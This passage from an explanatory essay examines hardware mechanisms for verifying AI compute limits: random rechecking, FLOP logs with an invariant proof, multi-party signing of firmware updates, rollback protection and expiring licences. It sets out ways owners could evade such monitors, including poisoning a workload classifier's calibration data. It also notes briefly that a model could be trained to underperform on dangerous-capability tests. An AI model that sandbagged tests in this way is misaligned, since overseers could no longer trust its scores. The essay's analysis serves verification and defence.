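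Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several measurements, since an attacker would have to falsify all of them. This helps only if the measurements can fail separately. One flaw in the accelerator's firmware might corrupt both its counters and its memory reads, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is correct. Agreement between a counter and a separate power sensor would be stronger evidence, because an owner could hardly falsify the power reading without physically altering the equipment.

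### Rechecking work at random

The guarantee processor could also repeat some of the accelerator's work. It would choose random blocks of results from the operations the developer declared, read the inputs, redo the calculation and compare its answer with the accelerator's. At Petrie and Aarne's target speed, 1/192 that of a Blackwell chip, it could recheck about one block in 192.

If it checks each block with probability *p*, the chance that *n* falsified blocks all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1/192, a single falsified block escapes 99.5% of the time. The chance that all escape falls to about 95% for ten blocks, about 37% for 192, and about 0.5% for 1,000.

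These figures assume that the guarantee processor chooses each block to check independently of its other choices and of whether the block is false. If it checked every 192nd block on a fixed schedule, an owner could falsify the other 191 without being caught. It must also keep its choice secret until the accelerator has committed to a result, or the accelerator could falsify only the blocks that won't be checked. But it cannot wait long, because the accelerator will soon reuse the memory that holds the inputs. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, and that hidden state in the accelerator that affects its results would make checking difficult.

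Petrie and Aarne propose similar spot checks for network traffic to reduce the amount of cryptographic computation. The sender would attach what looks like a signature to every message, but only some signatures would be genuine, on a schedule that an eavesdropper could not predict. The cryptographic hardware would probably have to run all the time, since its activity might otherwise reveal which signatures were genuine. They concede that this uncertainty makes the system's security much harder to reason about.

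False memory reads are a more serious problem for rechecking. If the accelerator can supply invented inputs along with an output that matches them, every check will pass. All 1,000 falsified blocks would then go undetected, however fast the guarantee processor was. Rechecking therefore doesn't require trust in the accelerator's arithmetic, but it still requires a reliable way to read the accelerator's memory.

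The calculation also counts falsified blocks, not hidden FLOPs. An owner who wants to evade a cap would do extra work without declaring it and then bring the results into the declared run, and would have no reason to get sums wrong. Replacing all the weights of a large model would alter many blocks, so a check would probably catch it. But a long hidden computation might produce something small enough to fit into a few blocks, such as a short list of very useful training examples. Petrie and Aarne leave this problem to future research, and ask whether the checks can force an attacker to do more with each operation, so that a single alteration to the data is not enough.

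Measurements of time and power would help reveal undeclared operations. If the declared operations account for only 60% of the energy that the accelerator used, the owner would need to explain the other 40%.

### Speed and smallness

Rechecking one block in 192 conflicts with Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small. Even for an H100, 1/192 of the accelerator's speed is about 10 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A simple processor core completing one operation per cycle at a billion cycles per second would be about 10,000 times too slow. The guarantee processor would instead need many arithmetic circuits working in parallel, much like a small accelerator.

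Other items on Petrie and Aarne's list would also make the guarantee processor bigger. The version for a network card should ideally encrypt 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second and read the accelerator's memory directly. They also consider using a large language model to check the logs for signs of disguised workloads. Nobody knows how to analyse such a model completely, so it could not be part of a monitor that met Anderson's standard. It might still be useful for flagging cases for people to investigate.

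The speed target is not strict, however. Petrie and Aarne write that less speed "could be workable", and the arithmetic supports this for large clusters. A guarantee processor 100 times slower would recheck one block in 19,200, and an owner's chance of escaping detection would fall to 0.5% only after falsifying 100,000 blocks. Those blocks can be spread across the whole cluster, provided that every guarantee processor makes its own random choices. In a run on 16,000 chips, that is only about six blocks per chip. A slow processor would be much less useful against an owner who falsified a few blocks on a single machine.

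Freivalds' algorithm, a standard technique, can also check matrix multiplication, the main work of an AI accelerator, with less computation. Suppose the accelerator outputs *C* as the product of matrices *A* and *B*. The algorithm picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. The two always agree if *C* is correct, and they differ at least half the time if it is wrong. Twenty rounds with fresh random lists reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million.

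For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, direct recomputation takes 10¹² multiplications, while one round of this check takes about 3 × 10⁸. At a billion multiplications per second, recomputation would take 17 minutes and the check would take a third of a second per round, or six seconds for all twenty rounds. The method assumes exact arithmetic, but accelerators round their results. The comparison would therefore have to allow small differences, and the designers would need to show that an owner could not exploit them. The guarantee processor would still have to read all three matrices.

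Where the guarantee processor needs more speed, designers could split it into a small core and a fast arithmetic unit. The core would choose the blocks, compare the answers and control the interlock, while the arithmetic unit did the recomputation. As long as the arithmetic unit never received the accelerator's answer, an accidental error in it would usually cause a false alarm and would be unlikely to hide a violation. A backdoor in the unit could still hide one by copying the accelerator's false answers. Engineers could then concentrate the proof on the small core and use audits and several suppliers to guard against such a backdoor.

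## Stating a compute limit precisely enough to prove

Even a guarantee processor that monitored every operation would need a rule for deciding which operations count towards a particular model. Thousands of chips may work on the model for months, alongside other jobs. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who claims to use 20% of a data centre for training and 80% for running finished models, but is actually using all of it for one large training run. Another developer might describe a single long run as several unrelated short ones.

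The solution counts every operation that could have influenced the model, regardless of what the developer says the work was for. This count is exact as long as influence passes between chips only through data.

### Counting by source

In the method that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each device keeps a log with a separate entry for every source of work. A source is one session of one accelerator, from the moment it powers on until it restarts. The method has four steps:

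1. At start-up, the device clears the accelerator's memory, gives the session a new name and sets its own entry to zero.
2. As the accelerator works, the device adds each FLOP to its own entry.
3. When the device sends data to another accelerator, it attaches a copy of its whole log.
4. When the device receives data, it compares the attached log with its own and keeps the larger value for each source.

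The total for any piece of data is the sum of the entries in its log.

Suppose device A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to device B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. B's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. When A merges this log with its own, A's entry stays at 2,000 and the total is 3,000, which is correct. If each device instead kept only a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. After one more exchange with no further work, B's total would rise to 8,000 and A's to 13,000. Accelerators in a training run exchange data constantly, so these running totals would soon be meaningless.

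Keeping the larger of two running totals would also fail. If A performed 2,000 FLOPs, B independently performed 1,000, and B then sent its result to A, the total would be 2,000 instead of 3,000. The devices need to record where the work happened as well as how much there was. Computer scientists have used similar logs, called vector clocks, since the 1980s to work out which events in a network could have influenced which others.

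Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session's name and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. But every restart creates a new source. If all 16,000 chips in Meta's Llama 3 run had restarted after each of the 466 interruptions, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million entries and more than 200 MB. Designers could combine the entries of finished sessions, whose counts can no longer rise, but the proof would have to cover that step too.

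### The invariant and its proof

An invariant is a statement that remains true after every step a system can take. The invariant here is that, for every piece of data, the log records at least the work at each source that could have influenced it. In symbols, let *W*(*d*, *s*) be the number of FLOPs at source *s* that could have influenced data *d*, and let *L*(*d*, *s*) be the entry for *s* in the log that accompanies *d*. Then

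*L*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *W*(*d*, *s*) for every *d* and every *s*.

Adding up the entries for all sources shows that the logged total is at least as large as the true total. If the logged total is below the limit, the true total must be too.

By definition, an operation "could have influenced" everything its device holds afterwards and, through messages, everything other devices hold after receiving them. The relevant work at any source therefore runs without a gap from the start of the session. If a source's 2,000th operation could have influenced the data, so could the 1,999 before it.

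The proof is by induction. At start-up the memory is empty, so *L* and *W* are both zero. There are then three kinds of step to check:

- **Local work.** If the accelerator performs *n* FLOPs, *W* for its own session rises by *n*, and so does the log entry.
- **Sending.** The data leaves with a copy of the log, so *L* and *W* have the same values for the copy as for the original.
- **Receiving.** Suppose that the first *w*₁ operations at some source could have influenced what the device already holds, and the first *w*₂ could have influenced the new data. The longer stretch includes the shorter one, so together they cover max(*w*₁, *w*₂) operations. The device sets its entry to max(*l*₁, *l*₂), where *l*₁ and *l*₂ are the two logged values. Since *l*₁ ≥ *w*₁ and *l*₂ ≥ *w*₂, the new entry is still large enough.

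Taking the maximum also keeps the count correct when the network is unreliable. If a message arrives twice, the second copy changes nothing, because max(*l*, *l*) = *l*. If an old message arrives late, its smaller counts have no effect. If a message never arrives, its data influences nothing, so the receiver has nothing to count.

The invariant rules out undercounting but not overcounting. A device that entered the largest possible number for every source would satisfy the invariant but be useless. Engineers could prove a second theorem to exclude this. If the local counter is exact, the same induction proves equality.

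Even an exact count of operations may be much higher than the number a developer would attribute to training. At their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 16,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 37 days. If they spent that time answering users' questions and exchanging data with one another, their logs would reach a 10²⁶ limit without any training. Developers would have to restart devices between jobs to keep the counts separate.

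### What the theorem assumes

The proof depends on several assumptions that the code cannot establish. In the table, B performs 1,000 FLOPs and then receives a result that took A 2,000 FLOPs to compute, so the correct total is 3,000. Each row shows what B would report if one assumption were false.

| Assumption | How it fails | Total in B's log |
|---|---|---|
| The local counter is truthful | A's accelerator reports half its work | 2,000 |
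| No data travels without its log | A's result reaches B over an unmonitored cable | 1,000 |
| Imported data contains no hidden computation | The owner exports A's result and gives it to B as "training data" | 1,000, plus a record of the import |
| A restart erases the memory | A's result survives a restart, and A then sends it to B | 1,000 |
| No further work affects a message after its log has left | A performs its last 500 FLOPs while it is sending, and they change the end of the message | 2,500 |
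| Every session has a different name | A and B use the same name | 2,000 |

In every row, B's firmware would run exactly as the engineers had proved and would sign a false total.

The counter and the cables depend on what the interlock can detect, and the logs need authentication so that nobody can alter them in transit. Petrie and Aarne would clear the memory by cutting the accelerator's power until the contents are lost. Device names of 16 random bytes will practically never match by accident. But an owner who controlled the random-number generator could give every device the same name, and a cluster of thousands might then report roughly the work of one device.

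The problem with messages is that the log is sent before the data, and a large block of data takes time to send. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance to the sender's entry for work done during the transfer, and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeded it. The allowance can be generous. In the time an H100 takes to send a gigabyte over PCIe, it could perform about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations. Across 16,000 chips, that totals about one part in 400 million of a 10²⁶-operation limit. The error doesn't accumulate, because receivers keep the largest value rather than adding the allowances together.

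New data could also arrive during the transfer and influence the end of the outgoing message, so the interlock would hold incoming data until the transfer was complete. This might slow training, since developers try to make their chips compute and communicate at the same time. Two devices sending to each other could also get stuck, each waiting with a full buffer for the other to finish. The invariant would hold even then, so engineers would need a separate proof that the devices never block each other.

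### Imported data and the three-month delay

Every training run needs data from outside, and an owner could hide the results of an earlier run in that data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device record the hash and size of everything it imports. An auditor could inspect the same data, perhaps by checking the sources of random samples, and publish a matching hash. Alternatively, the device could accept only old data. The owner would have to show that somebody had recorded the data's hash months earlier, for example on a public blockchain.

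A delay on importing data would slow down a developer who tried to continue a run beyond the limit. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the devices stop at 10²⁶ FLOPs and imported data must be at least three months old. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ could export the unfinished model at the limit, wait three months, then import it and continue training. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 10 restarts and at least 30 months.

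Ten runs need only nine restarts, however, so the waiting would come to 27 months. On 16,000 H100s at top speed, the runs themselves would add about a year, for a total of 39 months. On 100,000 H100s they would add about two months, for a total of 29 months, slightly less than Petrie and Aarne's minimum.

More seriously, this arithmetic assumes the runs happen one after another. A developer with enough chips could train ten models at once with 10²⁶ FLOPs each, export them, wait three months and combine them. By the invariant's measure, the combined model would contain 10²⁷ FLOPs of work after a single delay, though it might well be less capable than a model from one continuous run. Petrie and colleagues think the gain from combining models outside the system is unlikely to exceed what a tenfold increase in computation would bring. They would allow for it by setting a cautious limit on which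 models may leave the devices.

They also describe a system of several separately trained networks, each handling the questions it answers best. The networks exchange almost no data, so no log would connect them. Regulators could instead ask developers to report their training runs, then look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

Whether 27 months is long enough depends on how fast the computation used to train frontier systems grows. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it has doubled about every six months. At that pace it would grow about 23-fold in 27 months, so a developer who took that long to increase its computation tenfold would fall behind an unrestricted rival.

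Some data, such as a user's question, cannot wait three months. Petrie and Aarne would admit small amounts without an explanation and keep a running total. The whole cluster would have to share one allowance, because 16,000 devices importing 1 MB a day each could together take in a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about 42 days.

### Which operations count as training

The log's total has an exact meaning, but existing law regulates a different quantity. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs to train it. The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a precise and exhaustive list unfeasible, so it gives examples, several of which differ from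 what the log would record.

| Work | European Commission | Log of all possible influences |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Included | Omits a discarded sample if its device never sends anything that reaches the model |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one | Need not be included | Included, if the outputs arrive with their log |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs | Need not be included | Included, if the scores arrive with their log |
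| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not be included | Included |
| Evaluating the model | Need not be included | Included, if training then continues in the same session |

The log is usually the stricter measure, but it can undercount the compute used on discarded samples. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that the log may miss work on messages that no device sends, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning. Suppose 100 devices each use 1,000 FLOPs to generate a sample, and only the ten with good samples send anything. The log would show 10,000 FLOPs, while the total under the Commission's rule would be 100,000.

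Petrie and colleagues describe a method, compute accounting, that could expose the missing work. The owner would account for everything the chips did, including time spent idle, until the total matched the data centre's full capacity. They propose it as a way to prove that no model above the limit exists, but it would also require the owner to explain what the other 90 devices were doing.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could game any rule that left out discarded work and repeated calculations. The paper proposes counting all of a project's computation, with exceptions for existing open resources and for activities done only to reduce risks to society. No one could prove from a log of operations that the second exception applies, because it depends on the developer's purpose.

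A log with reliable counters could also be far more precise than the estimates the Commission accepts, which need only be within 30%. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for a model that had really used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. It would be simplest for a treaty to define its limit as the log's total, although developers would then have to include work that European law lets them leave out.

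The same proof would work for any numerical limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify thresholds, with strict limits on total training ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOPs. One proposal also limits post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, to 10²³ FLOPs. Enforcing that limit would require an exact definition of where the main run ends and post-training begins.

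An exact count of training compute would still leave out the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer, with no extra training. None of the legal thresholds it surveys applies to this later compute.

### Declared compute graphs and Rice's theorem

Rules about how a developer trained a model require more than a compute total. In Petrie and Aarne's preferred method, the developer would declare each operation and the guarantee processor would check it. This would produce a compute graph, a record of every operation, the blocks of data it used and the blocks it produced.

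If the calculation is fixed, the developer can declare the whole graph in advance. This isn't possible for a model such as DeepSeek's V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and selects them as it runs. The developer would instead have to declare each operation as it happened.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would generate about 10 KB of these records a second, so 100,000 accelerators would generate 1 GB a second, or nearly 8 million GB over a 90-day run. No single device could store that much. A FLOP limit or a list of approved datasets avoids this problem because each device can update its log and discard the details, but a rule about the pattern of the whole computation might require details from many devices at once.

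Rice's theorem rules out a perfect check on programs before they run. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever train a model. Someone could give it a program that first runs another program, *P*, and trains a model only if *P* finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

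The theorem does not apply to a graph declared in advance or a log of past operations, because each is a finite list that the device can read through. It also does not apply to a FLOP limit, because that limit concerns how much work a program does, not what it computes. A device can always find out whether a program exceeds 10²⁶ operations by running it and stopping at the limit. Predicting the answer could take about as much computation as the run itself, but the guarantee processor does not need to predict it.

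The theorem also allows a checker that errs only by rejecting some harmless programs, which developers would then have to rewrite. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving developers access to the hardware only through a restricted set of commands, perhaps without loops that depend on the data. Engineers could then try to prove that the checker never accepts a forbidden program.

### Rules without an exact definition

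One way to formalise a ban on reinforcement learning is to forbid any update to a model's weights that depends on the model's own outputs. A guarantee processor with a complete compute graph could check this by tracing whether data from any output reached an update. But the rule would also forbid ordinary training on text the model had written.

A narrower definition would forbid updates only if a score for the output entered the calculation. A developer could then score 100 outputs, discard the worst 90 and train on the rest, so the scores would shape the model without entering any update calculation. The developer could also export the outputs, score them elsewhere and import the best as new data. Engineers could prove that a program applied either definition correctly, but the parties would have to choose between them. Petrie and colleagues doubt that knowing whether a developer used reinforcement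 learning would be very useful by itself.

"Safe" is even harder to define precisely. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for weaknesses, which its user may want to repair or exploit. If the operations are identical in both cases, no rule based on them can allow one and forbid the other. A treaty could instead require that a model score below some level on a test of dangerous tasks. The guarantee processor could confirm that the test took place and what the score was, but not that the score reflected the model's real abilities, because a developer might have trained the model to underperform.

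Workload classification uses broader categories. O'Gara and colleagues use the term for distinguishing AI from other computing, or one stage of a model's development from another, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses it for distinguishing development from deployment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves open how finely to define a workload, and says a model answering questions about sports would probably look much as it does when answering questions about cybersecurity.

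Some classifiers need very little information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, such as power and memory use, taken once a second. Such coarse readings may show that a chip is training a model, but they are unlikely to show what the training rewards.

The parties could also define permitted work by example. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current of one H200 GPU while it was idle or running a finished model. The monitor, a statistical model fitted to these recordings, flagged anything sufficiently different. To score the results, Kimpson counted a five-second window as training if it contained at least one complete update of the weights. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds,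 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a small model, and nobody adapted the hidden training to evade this particular monitor.

In this approach the recordings act as the specification, and the owner may be able to corrupt them. The monitor's threshold was the score that 95% of a set of permitted recordings fell below. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in that set raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training, which ran alongside permitted work. The monitor raised no extra alarms that might have revealed the problem, and it still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, so an inspector who tested it with open training would have thought it was working. A proof that the firmware compared each score with the threshold correctly would still have been valid, so the parties would need to supervise the recordings as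 closely as they checked the code.

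## Changing the rules without losing the proof

A proof about firmware covers only one version, so engineers who change the code have to show that the new version has the same property. A guarantee processor would need such changes, because treaty limits may change and engineers will find bugs. The update mechanism also gives an owner a way to defeat verified firmware by replacing it, without finding a flaw in it.

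### Approval by five of seven parties

In most products the manufacturer alone approves updates. In cars, for example, the manufacturer's root key authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security hardware in vehicles, warns that an attacker who compromised this process could distribute validly signed malicious firmware on a large scale. Petrie and Aarne would reduce this risk by requiring signatures from *k* of *n* parties.

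Suppose an update needs signatures from five of seven parties. To forge an update, an attacker must compromise five signers, by stealing their keys or winning them over. But three signers can block an update by refusing to sign, because only four remain. In general, if an update needs *k* signatures from *n* parties, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, but two refusals out of seven would leave five signers, which is enough to approve the update.

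The number of keyholders needed to forge an update and the number needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of keyholders, or eight in this case. If an update needed all seven signatures, an attacker would have to compromise every keyholder, but one refusal or one lost key would stop all updates.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one, other states could agree on a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by a single rival. Their basic scheme therefore requires a signature from every member of a small group of major states or blocs. The drawback is that the member most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules can be.

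The threshold could also depend on the type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. This would suit formal verification well, because engineers could prove the firmware correct for every FLOP limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, and the parties could then move the limit within that range without a new proof. The device would have to determine the type of update itself, because an attacker could label an entire new program as a parameter change.

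### Trying to prove the update check

Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for checking signatures is a sketch, and trying to prove it correct shows what a full version would have to add. Correct here means that the device accepts an update only if *k* distinct parties have approved it.

The program starts with an empty set of signers' names. For each signature, it either leaves the set unchanged or adds one authorised name, after using that signer's key to verify the signature on the firmware's hash. By induction, every name in the set has a valid signature. A set cannot contain the same name twice, so the program counts only distinct names, and it accepts the update only when the count reaches *k*. A failed check leaves the set unchanged, so nobody can block an update by placing a corrupted signature ahead of a genuine one from the same party.

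This proves that *k* distinct names have valid signatures, assuming that nobody can forge a signature or disturb the chip during the check. The names may still belong to fewer than *k* parties if the list contains the same key twice. In the five-of-seven scheme, a party with two names could then approve an update with only three other parties, or block one with only one other party.

The specification should also restrict *k*. If an update set *k* to eight with only seven signers, the device could never accept another update.

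Updates that change the list of signers or the threshold are a harder problem, because the theorem then guarantees only that each update satisfied the rule in force at the time. Five parties could remove the other two and lower the threshold to three, after which any three of them could rewrite the firmware. The designers could require all seven signatures for such changes, but one lost key would then freeze the list permanently.

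The code around the check must also install exactly the file that the program checked. If an owner could swap the file after the check but before installation, the theorem would still be true, but the device would run firmware that nobody had approved.

### Old firmware with valid signatures

In the pseudocode, the parties sign only a hash of the firmware. Suppose they approve version 7, discover a bug in it and release version 8. The signatures on version 7 remain valid, so the program would accept it again. Preventing this requires rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne list as a separate feature. A complete specification would combine it with the signature check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls rollback protection critical for firmware-based rules that change over time.

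Other designs sign more information. *FAARM* (2025), a scheme for checking the firmware of Mali GPUs, adds a manifest that gives the firmware's version number and intended processor. One signature covers both the firmware and the manifest, and the device rejects any version that is not newer than the last one it accepted. Nobody can then relabel an old version as new, or install firmware on a type of device the signers did not approve it for.

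As with the FLOP counter, the property to prove is that a number, here the version number, never goes down. But the owner controls the power supply, so the order of the steps matters. If the device installed version 8 before recording the new minimum, the owner could cut the power in between, run version 8 and later return to version 7. If the device recorded the minimum first, a power cut could leave it with no firmware it was allowed to run. The device should therefore store and check a complete copy of version 8 before raising the minimum.

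Rollback protection prevents an owner from attesting to the new rules and then secretly going back to the old ones. But Aarne and Petrie point out that it gives states a reason to delay updating, because a state that waited until its rivals had updated would briefly be the only one able to break the new rules.

It also means that the signers cannot withdraw a bad release by returning to the previous version. They would have to reissue the old program under a higher version number. The old proof would still apply if it did not depend on that number.

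### Licences that expire

If a device only provides evidence of compliance, updates can be voluntary, because its attestation records which rules it applied. If the device has to enforce new rules, an owner could decline to install them. An order to stop would not work either, since the owner controls what reaches the device and could block the order. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to turn a device off remotely is to make it depend on a permission that expires.

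In Petrie and Aarne's design, each licence also specifies a minimum firmware version, and the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator if its firmware is older. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but create more work for operators. Licences can arrive by any route, so the chips do not need an internet connection. Frequent licences could arrive through a data diode, which would let data in but not out.

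The device could measure time with a secure clock or by counting its own processing cycles. If it counts cycles, an owner could leave chips idle and save the allowance for use after the rules change. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a possible remedy.

Expiry makes a refusal to sign much more powerful, because three of the seven signers could shut down every device within three months as well as block a new rule. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of signers extend the current version. But a state could then publicly approve a stricter update while secretly helping to extend the old version for its own data centres. Devices running the old version could not detect that the update existed.

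The risk depends on how many signatures an extension needs. If an update needs five signatures and an extension needs *e*, at least 5 + *e* − 7 of the seven parties must have signed both.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals needed to shut down every device | Parties that must have signed both the update and the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | At least 1 |
| 4 | 4 | At least 2 |
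| 5 | 3 | At least 3 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting approvals. If those processors worked correctly, a threshold of three approvals would be enough to rule out a secret extension, and a shutdown would take five refusals. They leave the details to further research.

### Three ways to keep the assurance

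A signature shows who approved a firmware update, but not whether the new firmware still has the proved property. The developers could publish a new proof with every release, build the device on a small verified base that never changes, or have the device check a proof before it installs an update.

| Approach | Who checks the proof | If five compromised signers approve bad firmware | What nobody can safely change later |
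|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh proof for each release | The signers, and anyone else who wants to | The device installs it | The start-up code, if it is permanent |
| Permanent verified base | All parties, before manufacture | The limits in the base still hold | The base and its limits |
| Proof-carrying code | The device | The device rejects it if it violates the built-in policy | The proof checker and the policy |

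A new proof for each release requires the least from the device. Before signing, each signer would run its own proof checker and confirm that the binary came from the program in the proof, for example by compiling the program itself. Each proof takes time, so if owners were already exploiting a bug, the signers might have to choose between releasing an unproved fix immediately and waiting for a proved one. The device also cannot verify that the signers checked the proof.

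A permanent base could contain the start-up code, the update check and a hard stop at 10²⁷ FLOPs. Later firmware could impose a lower limit but never a higher one. Engineers would prove that the stop works whatever program runs above the base, even a malicious one, so they could change that program without proving the stop again. But the parties would have to decide in advance what the base should enforce, and nobody could correct it afterwards.

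### Restricting future rules

Dalrymple's original vision needed an ambitious base of this kind to prevent future rules from undermining privacy or security. Petrie and colleagues judge this "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. The formal language for rules would need exact definitions of forbidden features, such as a backdoor or a requirement to "phone home" to an authority. It would also have to be general enough to express useful future rules, yet simple enough for people to work out what each rule could do. The firmware that enforced the restrictions would have to be correct from the start.

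The ban on phoning home, for example, would be hard to define. A base could forbid the device to send messages to an authority, but the authority could still withhold the next licence until the owner emailed a report. Petrie and Aarne themselves suggest making licences depend on evidence of compliance. Fairness is no easier to define. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could precisely specify a ban on rules that favour particular states.

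They consider a ratchet, which would allow rules only to become more permissive, more feasible. For a FLOP limit, the device would only need to check that the new limit was at least as high as the old one. But for rules written as arbitrary programs, no general procedure can decide whether one program permits everything that another does. The designers could avoid this problem by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that benefited them. However, nobody could then force owners to fix a security flaw or accept a restriction in response to a new danger.

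Restrictions could also be temporary. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner voluntarily accepts a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early. Any mistake in the rules would last only until the period ended.

The case against restricting future rules is convincing for broad principles such as privacy and fairness, but some narrower restrictions need no special language. For example, a base could reject any update that lowered the approval threshold below five. This check takes a single comparison and would be a realistic target for proof.

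### Fallback rules that nobody can revoke

Instead of shutting down when its licence expires, a device could revert to simple fallback rules. These might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow outside connection, along with specific workloads the authorities had once approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare them to a bill of rights. States might be more willing to give up a veto if the worst outcome was a return to the fallback. Deciding how permissive to make the fallback would be difficult, because a generous one would weaken the main rules and a very strict one would protect almost nothing.

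The fallback protects owners only if the signers cannot revoke it, but then the signers cannot force a repair either. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside, since a security flaw in the fallback would remain unless users agreed to fix it. An owner who found such a flaw could let the licences lapse and exploit it on every device.

Fallback rules would therefore be worth the effort of a proof, if the designers could keep them small. But a proof would not help if the rules became outdated. Better algorithms might let a small cluster train a dangerous model, and Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not discover how dangerous an approved model is until long after its release.

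### Proof-carrying code

The idea of having the receiver check a proof comes from operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted a kernel to run programs from untrusted sources at full speed. Their method has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do and what it may assume when it starts.
2. The sender proves that the program obeys the policy and attaches the proof.
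3. The receiver computes a logical formula from the program's instructions. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The receiver then checks that the attached proof really proves that formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs without further safety checks.

In one of their examples, the kernel gives a program access to two words of memory. The program may write to the second word only if the first, *t*, is not zero. Let *W* mean that this write is allowed. The policy provides the assumption that *t* ≠ 0 implies *W*. If the program tests *t* and writes only when it is not zero, the essential part of the formula to be proved is also "*t* ≠ 0 implies *W*", which follows immediately. If the program writes without testing *t*, the formula requires *W* itself, which the assumption is not enough to prove, so the sender cannot supply a valid proof.

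The receiver computes the formula from the program it received, so most tampering makes the check fail. Any altered program that still passes obeys the policy. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, Necula calls reliance on signatures weak because even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which are small programs that select network messages. The kernel needed to check each proof only once, which took one to three milliseconds. The filters ran faster than versions made safe by the other methods tested. Necula and Lee generated the proofs automatically, but the filters contained no loops. They regarded automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Necula later applied the method to a function with a loop, which required a statement of what stayed true on every pass.

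A guarantee processor could require both five signatures and a proof. The signers would choose the rules, and the proof requirement would prevent even five compromised signers from installing firmware that violated the built-in policy. For a FLOP cap, the policy might require that the count never go down and that the accelerator stop at the limit. Those properties are harder to prove than the memory safety of a packet filter because they also involve the interlock, so the checking times from 1996 are a poor guide. Finding the proof would be the hard part, and the developers would do it rather than the device.

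The device would still depend on the proof checker, the program that computes the formula, and the policy. Firmware that counted correctly but leaked a model's weights would satisfy a policy that covered only counting. An old firmware version would keep its valid proof, so the device would still need rollback protection.

Proof-carrying code might partly solve the problem of repairing fallback rules. The device could require any new fallback to come with a proof that it still allows everything the original guaranteed owners. The signers could then fix bugs without gaining the power to take those rights away, and could include the repair in an ordinary update. But the repair would reach only devices whose owners installed that update. An owner who discovered the bug first could let the licences lapse and never install the update.

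## Verified processor cores and kernels that could be used

Researchers have already proved much about small processor cores and operating-system kernels, so a team building a guarantee processor could start from those results. But most of the results come from separate projects, and they are not all compatible.

### Open designs and Nvidia's firmware

Petrie and Aarne list three open-source alternatives to closed security processors such as Intel's Management Engine: the start-up checkers OpenTitan and Caliptra, and TROPIC01, a security chip from the Czech company Tropic Square. They recommend the three for their openness but cite no proof about any of them.

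Some of the work of verifying OpenTitan is already done, because its main processor is Ibex, a small 32-bit core that researchers have checked formally. A proof about Ibex does not cover the rest of OpenTitan, which includes cryptographic circuits and memory controllers.

Nvidia's firmware is harder to assess, because "formally verified" could mean only that a program never fails while running, for example by reading outside an array or dividing by zero, or that it also computes the right answer. The AdaCore paper that Petrie and Aarne cite concerns SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language with tools for both kinds of proof. For the second kind, programmers must also write down what the right answer is.

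SPARK's default checks catch an overflow in the FLOP counter if the programmer gives the counter an ordinary integer type, because SPARK then requires a proof that it never exceeds its maximum. They miss the fault if the programmer chooses a modular type, which returns to zero by design.

### A core checked against its instruction set

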